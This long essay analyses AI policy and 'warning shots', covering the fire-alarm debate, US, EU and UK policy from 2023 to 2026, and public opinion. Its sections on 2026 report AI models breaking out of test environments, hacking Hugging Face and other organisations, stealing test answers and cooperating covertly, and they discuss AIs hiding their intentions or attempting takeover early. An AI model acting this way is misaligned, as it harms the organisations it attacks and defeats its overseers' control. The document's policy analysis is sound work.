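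The second premise looks weaker now than it did in 2022. Even then, a policy worker in Britain commented on the EA Forum's copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that they had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic. Another reader asked whether restricting gain-of-function research within a year would make Soares more hopeful. The United States did restrict it, but only in 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began. A delay that long after an AI incident could use up all the time available.

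The fourth premise drew the most argument. Kokotajlo replied that governments are competent at some hard tasks and incompetent at easier ones, and that it was still reasonable to hope for perhaps a 10% chance of sensible action on AI. Other commenters listed successes, such as limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, fixing the Y2K computer bug and tracking asteroids. None of these closely resembles AI. One commenter recalled research finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", and many companies and governments want advanced AI. Nuclear history also includes a less encouraging case, in which physicists persuaded Western governments that an atomic bomb was possible and those governments hurried to build one.

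A defender of Soares on the EA Forum argued that AI is a harder problem than any that governments have solved, so advocates would have to get a government to perform better than any has before. That depends on what the advocates ask for. A permanent worldwide halt would have no real precedent, but governments already require companies in many industries to test products before selling them. The pandemic is therefore stronger evidence against the most ambitious proposals than against AI policy proposals in general.

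The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah hoped that a warning shot would make AI companies more careful, and did not expect the main benefit to come from governments. Thomas Larsen estimated the chances of a similar outcome: under 10% that a warning shot happens, 80% that researchers and companies then put more resources into safety, and 70% that this is enough. Multiplied together, these give less than 5.6%. Another commenter doubted the 80% figure and offered a bet on it.

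The forecaster Eli Lifland separately estimated the chance that warning shots decide whether humanity avoids catastrophe. Lifland gave 75% to at least one warning shot happening, 50% to the community having a good plan, 35% to its having enough influence to get the plan carried out, and 5% to the plan deciding the outcome. Multiplied together, these give about 0.66%, which Lifland considered high for work on AI risk. On these figures, raising the chance of a good plan to 100% would double the total to 1.3%. Larsen and Lifland were both guessing quickly, and their estimates of the chance of any warning shot differ more than sevenfold. Lifland was willing to count an event that scares people about AI without accurately representing the main danger, which may explain part of the gap.

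### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no single event would make it socially safe for everyone to take advanced AI seriously. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Only 10% of students responded when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

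*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that people in a group may ignore smoke because they are afraid of looking panicky. Each one stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky was mainly answering researchers who wanted to put off safety work until advanced AI was closer. The essay also claims that five years before major inventions arrive, they often seem decades away, even to leading scientists. In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay in October 2017, one reader objected that AI had the opposite record of always being ten years away. Years of premature predictions give people another reason to hesitate, besides embarrassment.

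In a reply, the AI forecasting researcher Katja Grace (2021) doubts that even fire alarms work this way. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, the person surrounded by calm actors stayed even though a fire alarm also rang. Grace thinks groups usually become concerned in stages, as evidence builds and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. She knew of no single alarm behind concern about climate change, the hole in the ozone layer or early genetic engineering.

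A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that its argument could not explain Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* or the poor response to Covid-19. Grace does not go as far as claiming that groups handle danger well, which is the view these cases count against. The essay concedes that fear of embarrassment slows people down and that the normal process may not be good enough for AI.

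Grace also observes that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should then do, when being cautious is not embarrassing. A trigger written into law before an emergency could do the same for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has proposed five severity levels for loss of control over AI. According to IST's *Q&A* (2026), people can still reverse the problem at level 3 but may start to lose that ability at level 4, when a system might be actively concealing what it does. A government using this scale would need to act by level 3. However, the levels do not oblige anyone to act, and officials would still have to agree on which one they had reached.

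### The timing problem

A warning can prevent a catastrophe only if:

time of the warning + time needed to respond < point of no return

Suppose that, at today's rate of progress, three years separate the first AI able to cause an unmistakable incident from the point of no return. A law that took 22 months to pass, like the one that created the American consumer finance agency, would arrive 14 months before that point. If AI progressed twice as fast, the gap would shrink to 18 months and the same law would be four months late. A ready-made proposal shortens the response time, but it cannot help if the warning comes after the point of no return.

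The warning could be delayed because an AI capable of causing a catastrophe may also be able to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. Any system caught earlier may be too weak to frighten anyone. Soares and Yudkowsky expect this, and *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that any clear disaster would almost have to come from a much less capable AI. People might then draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a biological weapon, the model's developer could argue that a smarter model would have recognized the trick.

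If Anyone Builds It allows that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence even if the AI involved was far from superintelligent. It compares this to how American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the September 11 attacks as an opportunity to invade. On this view, officials can act on a misleading warning if they already know what they want to do. That makes persuading them beforehand at least as important as explaining the incident correctly afterwards.

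*Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to expect earlier failures. Companies frequently retrain and replace their models, so a model that expected to be changed before it was powerful enough to take control might make a premature attempt, though it might wait if it trusted later models to share its goals. AI systems also have uneven abilities, so one that was expert at hacking could misjudge another part of its plan and get caught. Progress could also slow down, which would leave more time for things to go wrong on a small scale. The post makes this case with only moderate confidence and does not claim that a prominent warning is likely.

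The incidents of 2026 partly support this case. Models have visibly misbehaved in the real world while people could still shut them down, so the early prediction that everything would seem fine until the catastrophe was wrong. But catching some models does not show that developers would catch a more capable one that was trying to hide. A large warning shot could also bring the point of no return closer. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that a severe pandemic could leave governments too burdened to regulate AI while barely slowing the companies that develop it.

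### Do repeated incidents build concern or wear it out?

If the world gets a long series of small incidents, people may gradually accept each new state of affairs as normal, which *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls "frog boiling". It gives the example of drones dropping tear gas in 2018 and 2024, which caused outrage in the regions concerned but no lasting response. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts a similar reaction to models that try to escape. People will dismiss the first attempts because they are rare and happen in contrived tests, and by the time the attempts become more competent, they will be old news.

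Repetition could instead make concern more respectable, as Grace's account implies. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an EA Forum post from September 2026, describes how the Hugging Face incident made the danger feel real to someone who had found the arguments convincing for years. Elmore describes a similar moment on first seeing a computer talk, but attributes most of its effect to having already spent years thinking about what such an event would mean. Both people were already involved with the subject, so their experiences are weak evidence of how the public reacts. They do suggest that an incident persuades people more easily when they already know the argument it supports.

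American polls show no sign that the public is getting used to AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of people who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half of Americans are worried about it, as are 48% of those who use it every day.

Incidents may not be the main reason opinions of AI are souring. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that they were already souring in March, before the summer's hacking incidents. Worry about jobs is an obvious alternative explanation. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Anger about jobs could help pass an AI law, but that law would probably be about employment.

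Support for regulation is also broad. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to encourage innovation. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority would make AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks. But a September 2026 poll covered in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. Soares drew a stronger conclusion from the Hugging Face incident.

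*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who consider AI a high risk are more likely to support regulating it, while political ideology made no difference. Incidents that make people see more risk could therefore increase support for regulation in both parties. But the survey measured only a correlation, and people who favor regulation in general may be quicker to see risks.

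Polls taken months apart cannot separate the effect of an incident from the effects of everything else that happened in between. A better test would be to interview the same people shortly before and after each of several incidents, and check whether the fifth changed their opinions as much as the first. Researchers would also have to track news coverage, because the public could grow more worried about AI overall while editors give each new incident less space.

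## What have AI incidents and alarms changed so far?

Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has alarmed the public several times, for different reasons. In 2023 experts issued warnings, although no accident had happened. In 2024 and 2025 families blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers. In 2026 AI models broke into real organizations' computers, and a researcher's resignation post drew more than 100 million views. California also passed an AI safety law in 2025 without a preceding disaster. These episodes can be compared by asking which proposals officials already had, what they adopted, whether it bound anyone, and how long it lasted.

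### The alarm of 2023

The alarm about AI in 2023 began with a product that worked better than most people expected. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models.

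Officials wanted ideas in 2023 but had little finished text to work from. The March open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short outline for an AI licensing agency, which Congress never enacted.

The White House acted without a vote in Congress. In July, seven companies promised to test their models before release. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an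 institute to test advanced models.

Much of this lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. At a summit in Paris that February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration, and Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Both testing institutes dropped "safety" from their names in the first half of 2025.

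But the institutes survived, much as Downs would have predicted. In August 2026 the British institute reported a serious incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model, so the alarm of 2023 had helped fund the people who detected part of the next one. The executive order, which depended on a single president, had ended long before.

The European Union was already considering its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, when ChatGPT appeared. Legislators then added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. They reached agreement in December 2023, and those duties took effect in August 2025. The EU would almost certainly have passed some AI law without ChatGPT, so the alarm mainly changed the contents of a pending bill, as happened with the American drug law of 1938. In November 2025 the Commission proposed revising the AI Act to delay its rules on high-risk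 uses.

China moved fastest: its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and a softened version took effect that August. The regulator had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, which gave it a model to follow. The 2023 rules deal largely with what chatbots may say and do little about the risk of losing control of an AI system.

### A California bill returns without a disaster

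In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have made developers write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failures led to mass casualties or comparable damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones in sensitive uses might be just as dangerous.

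Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, favored transparency over detailed controls, and Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around similar ideas. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. Large developers must now publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and follow them. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents, but it leaves out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, outside audits and liability provisions.

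No AI catastrophe happened between the two bills, so this change did not require a crisis. Kingdon's idea of "softening up" explains it better, because the same sponsor returned with a version that answered the governor's objections and gave some opponents less to fear. The US Senate also helped in July 2025 by voting 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left states free to act while Congress did nothing.

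Whether the year of compromise was worth it depends on what the lost provisions would have done. A published safety plan lets outsiders see when a company breaks its commitments, but it cannot stop a company whose plan is weak. But SB 1047 reduced no risk, because it never became law. By compromising, its supporters got a law that later bills can strengthen, without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

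### Deaths linked to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after becoming attached to one of the chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI. Parents from both families testified in the Senate the following month.

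A California bill on companion chatbots was already well advanced by then. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit, and Newsom signed it as SB 243 that October. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user that the chatbot is a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. The day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because it might have kept minors off chatbots altogether. A New York law with similar aims took effect in November 2025.

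The whole process took about a year from the first lawsuit. During that time, OpenAI also introduced parental controls, and Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawsuits have continued since. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using a template from an earlier case against Meta.

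Congress has also passed one law against a specific AI harm, after teenage victims campaigned for it. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

In all of these cases, legislators could name the victims and the product, and the remedy plainly addressed the harm. No organized group wanted to defend the conduct. These laws are good evidence that AI incidents can produce binding rules quickly. They are weak evidence about how legislators would respond to catastrophic risk, where the worst harm has not happened and the remedies would cost the whole industry far more. The governor who signed the chatbot law had vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk, a year earlier.

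### Break-ins by AI models in 2026

AI safety was already a topic of discussion in Washington before the summer of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* links this to the release of two powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, and describes talks on AI safety between American and Chinese leaders in Beijing that spring. The US government restricted Fable, a new Anthropic model, in June and had lifted the restrictions by July 6, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

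On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their usual safeguards removed. The models broke out and stole the answers to one test from Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and they were on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed. They also got into other companies' systems.

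OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 Anthropic reported finding three incidents, in 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others of similar severity. The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. CNN and The Indian Express then reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

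Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents over the summer. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet while their instructions said they had no access. In a longer assessment in September, it concluded that the models had behaved badly by dismissing evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation of the same situation, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

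Anthropic also emphasized that the models never strayed from their assigned exercises, tried to hide what they had done or worked together. OpenAI's case differed in at least one respect, because its agents had been communicating and collaborating, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Blaming a configuration mistake supports laws that require better-run tests, while blaming recklessness in the model supports laws that limit the model. For more than a month, officials had only the milder explanation, which came from the company whose conduct was in question. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself and for publishing the record of its worst case. It also gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, wide access to investigate for at least eight weeks. But the dispute over how to frame what happened started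 in July, and an inquiry that begins in September cannot settle it.

Members of Congress already had a draft bill to work from. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in early June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. By early August the two had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Including internal use matters because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released to the public. Another bipartisan pair introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow or shut down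 their systems.

The incident also prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek to add language on containing AI models to the draft FRONTIER Act and to ask for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In the successful cases of 1938 and 1996, a text was likewise ready before the event and was quickly amended to match it. The FRONTIER Act, however, had not passed by the November elections.

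AI companies have changed more than the law has. Anthropic tightened its monitoring, hardened its test environments and set new requirements for outside partners. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Hubinger and Shah hoped that a warning would make developers more careful, and these responses suggest that it partly did. But the responses were voluntary, and a company under pressure from competitors could reverse its new precautions without telling anyone.

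### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he believed AI could cause human extinction and neither Anthropic nor its rivals were acting responsibly. He told Axios that he had given up equity that would have vested two months later (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). By then, his announcement had more than 115 million views.

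Other researchers had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in 48 hours. Coxon's post drew sixteen to a hundred times as many. Views are a rough measure, since one person can account for several, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

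There are three possible explanations for the size of Coxon's audience, and they can all be partly true. The public had already grown hostile to AI for other reasons, especially the data centers the industry was building. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) adds that the Hugging Face incident and new mathematical results had made AI seem more important to people outside the industry. Lichtenberg also considers what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against the warning.

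Colleagues supported the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* notes that he also considered current models low-risk but worried about future systems that help build more capable successors. Within days, chief executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

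This was close to ideal for anyone with a proposal ready. A large audience had heard the core argument about extinction, and part of the industry agreed with it. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Members of both chambers had also introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

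OpenAI backed bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, but *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no consensus in Congress behind any approach. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) pointed to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. At the end of the month, Johnson was promising "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

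The dozens of bills may even have made agreement harder, because policy entrepreneurs struggle to present one proposal as the answer when many compete. In September 2026, members of Congress could choose among a pause, a kill switch, a federal standard that overrode state laws, and other proposals, each with different supporters. A simpler explanation, following Sabatier, is that the people who controlled the White House and the agenda in Congress had not changed their beliefs since June.

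### The White House changes its tone

Trump changed his position on AI several times in ten weeks. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later, he invited the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House, where six companies signed an accord with him.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies are expected to maintain strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and each set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. All of these steps are voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

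The accord resembles the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which also came out of a White House meeting a few months into an alarm. Its promises of outside auditors and board committees are more specific than most of what companies promised then. California had removed outside audits from SB 53 only a year earlier, and the accord brings them back as a promise that nobody can enforce.

In October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and Irwin report that at its first meeting it commissioned a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting. In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. On November 19, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Trump sometimes accepted that the subject was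 serious, but he had not accepted binding rules on developers.

In August the White House also announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it, which makes it hard to judge. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still asking to see it two months later.

The American measures of 2026 look quite different once the binding ones are separated from the announcements:

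| Measure | When | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model | June | Yes, but the government lifted them by early July |
| New York's pause on large new data centers | Summer | Yes, for one year |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced by early August | Only if they become law |
| White House evaluation framework | August | Unclear, because the text is secret |
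| White House accord with six companies | September 29 | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | October | No, its first tasks were a study and incident reporting |
| Ballot measures restricting data centers | November 3 | Yes, in the places that passed them |

### Responses outside the United States

British politicians reacted to Coxon's resignation within days. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of out-of-control models. Both were proposals by individuals, but Labour's 2024 election manifesto had already promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The party therefore had a commitment to return to, though one much less developed than a bill.

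The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September. Their leaders had discussed AI safety in the spring, and reports of a September meeting were circulating by early August. Neither the summer's incidents nor Coxon's resignation started the talks, though the incidents may have made them more urgent.

In the European Union, the most relevant rules were those that legislators added to a pending AI bill after ChatGPT's release. They require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess the risks and report serious incidents. Under the law's original timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Europe therefore already had duties in law that Congress was still debating when the year's alarms came. It was ahead because the Commission had drafted the bill before most people had heard of large language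 models.

### How long the attention lasted

After the 2023 alarm, interest in binding federal rules faded within about a year. The 2026 alarm had lasted more than four months by late November, mainly because new events kept renewing it. Thousands of people who had never read a technical report heard about the July break-ins, the September resignation, the accord and the elections, each from a different part of the news.

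Investors were less troubled. Anthropic's initial public offering on November 19 raised more than $81 billion, the largest ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A day earlier, the Center for AI Safety had led a public statement about the risks the company was taking, which gathered more than 1,000 signatures. AI companies also faced new lawsuits over loss of control. Court cases have kept deaths linked to chatbots in the news for two years, and the new lawsuits could do the same for the break-ins, regardless of what Congress does.

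By November many people were ready to suspect AI whenever a computer system failed. Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault led the Federal Aviation Administration to ground flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. The one indirect connection was that organizations were hurrying to repair software flaws that AI had discovered, and hasty repairs can cause failures.

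An advocate who announced on the first day that the outages were the long-awaited warning shot would have been wrong, and opponents would have remembered it. But if advocates wait for investigators, others will offer their explanations first. It would have been safer, and still true, to say that the outages showed how much depends on a few computer systems, whoever or whatever brings them down.

### Voters, data centers and the new Congress

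Polls suggest that the events of the summer and fall affected attention to AI more than opinion about it. In a survey published in June, before the break-ins became public, 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, a month after Coxon's resignation, 64% said that it was developing too fast. The questions may have been worded differently, which could hide a small shift in opinion, but a large one is unlikely. People who already thought AI was moving too fast may have come to care more about it, which these questions would not measure.

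Public opinion did turn against data centers, but this happened earlier, in February and March 2026, according to three sets of polls that Lichtenberg cites. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centers rapidly was not "a good thing", and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls, at least 71% opposed a data center in their own area. On July 18, two days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, people held 142 protests in 42 states. Humans First, the conservative group that organized them, had been objecting to local harms such as noise, water use and electricity bills.

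Politicians responded with binding measures. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on large new data centers, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict construction. On November 3, voters passed more than 30 local ballot measures against data centers. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity.

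If that estimate is roughly right, disputes over land and electricity could slow AI development in the United States more than any safety law has. This is the kind of spillover between policy fields that Nohrstedt and Weible described. People who want AI to slow down may welcome it, but they had drafted other policies. A moratorium limits where companies build, but they can build elsewhere, and it doesn't change how they test a model before using it.

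The 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. It also reports that one group supporting regulation of AI and data centers won all six races in which it spent money.

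Money from the AI industry had less effect than many politicians feared. A political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. In June it helped defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional primary. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that the winner had co-sponsored the same act. An opponent of the fund argued that its attacks had made Bores a serious candidate. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. According to Encode AI, an advocacy group, Fiefia stayed defiant on AI safety and won a seat in the state senate.

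Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Writing for the Cato Institute, which favors limited government, Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Revell also stresses that Trump keeps the veto (*How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, 2026).

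They differ because of the vote counts in Congress. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so for that they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim's forecast therefore depends on Trump signing a bill. On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trump was still telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation.

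## Can influence over AI policy fall and then recover?

In early 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." By December 2026 Democrats were preparing to take over Congress and, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), turning their attention to AI's dangers. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party could not wait until the 2028 election to deliver guardrails.

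People who work on AI policy are familiar with such swings. Whittlestone wrote in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, after the Paris summit, that policymakers' interest had "waxed and waned dramatically" in a few years. If advocates' influence only declines, they should use it while they have it, but if it can return, time spent preparing for the next rise may be worth more.

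### Three curves

A group's influence is how much more likely officials are to adopt a policy because that group worked for it. Influence is non-monotonic if it both falls and rises over time, for example by falling and later recovering. The numbers below are invented to show the difference between monotonic and non-monotonic influence. In each row, a group starts with an influence of 100 and loses a fifth of it every year until a major AI incident in year 3.

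| Curve | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 (incident) | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 |
| Decline with temporary peaks | 100 | 80 | 64 | 90 | 41 | 33 |
| Decline, then lasting recovery | 100 | 80 | 64 | 90 | 88 | 90 |

If this group's influence is in steady decline, the incident does not increase it, perhaps because officials ask somebody else for advice. If its influence rises only temporarily after incidents, officials listen for some months and then stop. A lasting recovery needs something that remains after the alarm fades, such as a sympathetic majority, a new agency or a reputation for having been right.

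A rush of invitations after an incident rules out steady decline, but it cannot show whether the group's new influence will last, because a temporary peak and a lasting recovery look the same in year 3. The difference becomes visible only after news coverage fades, when it becomes clear whether officials still answer the group's calls, ask it to testify and use its wording in routine bills. Anyone measuring influence should therefore compare each quiet period with the previous one. They should also measure the group's influence separately from interest in AI, because a legislator can start to care about AI and take advice from other people.

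One theory of government behavior predicts that peaks in influence will be temporary. A commenter on the forum post *Hinges and crises* quotes the writer Sammy Martin, who proposed in 2020 that governments react to imminent danger more strongly than many people expected, but can't sustain that reaction once the danger seems less immediate.

Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, explains the fall after 2023 as something closer to a steady decline. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it, and those experts also warned them about its risks. Two years later politicians thought they understood AI and could quickly look up which side an expert had taken in the fight over California's SB 1047, so experts could no longer make a fresh first impression. Leicht also thought that AI safety lacked three ordinary kinds of political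 leverage: voters who put the issue first, a party that had adopted it, and proposals uncontroversial enough for both parties to pass quietly.

Part of this pessimism has already proved wrong. Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028, but the morning after the 2026 midterms, Hashim noted that Democrats had repeatedly called AI a top priority and that some had mentioned it in their victory speeches. This is good evidence that AI safety is not in steady decline as an issue. It is weaker evidence that the experts who briefed politicians in 2023 can recover their influence, because they have lost their novelty and apparent neutrality, which are hard to regain.

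### Why influence might return

*Hinges and crises* starts from the idea that some periods offer far more influence over the long-term future than others. It argues that the influence within such a period is probably concentrated in particular years or months, and that people will often experience those as crises.

During Covid-19, much of academia suddenly turned to a subject that a small group had studied. The post expects a loud enough AI warning to raise demand for expertise in a similar way, with resources growing by many orders of magnitude. People who already knew the subject would then have a head start. But if the warning is about a rival country's model, a frightened government may mainly want people who can build a better one. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed a major education law in less than a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's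 budget had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. The money was meant to speed up American research.

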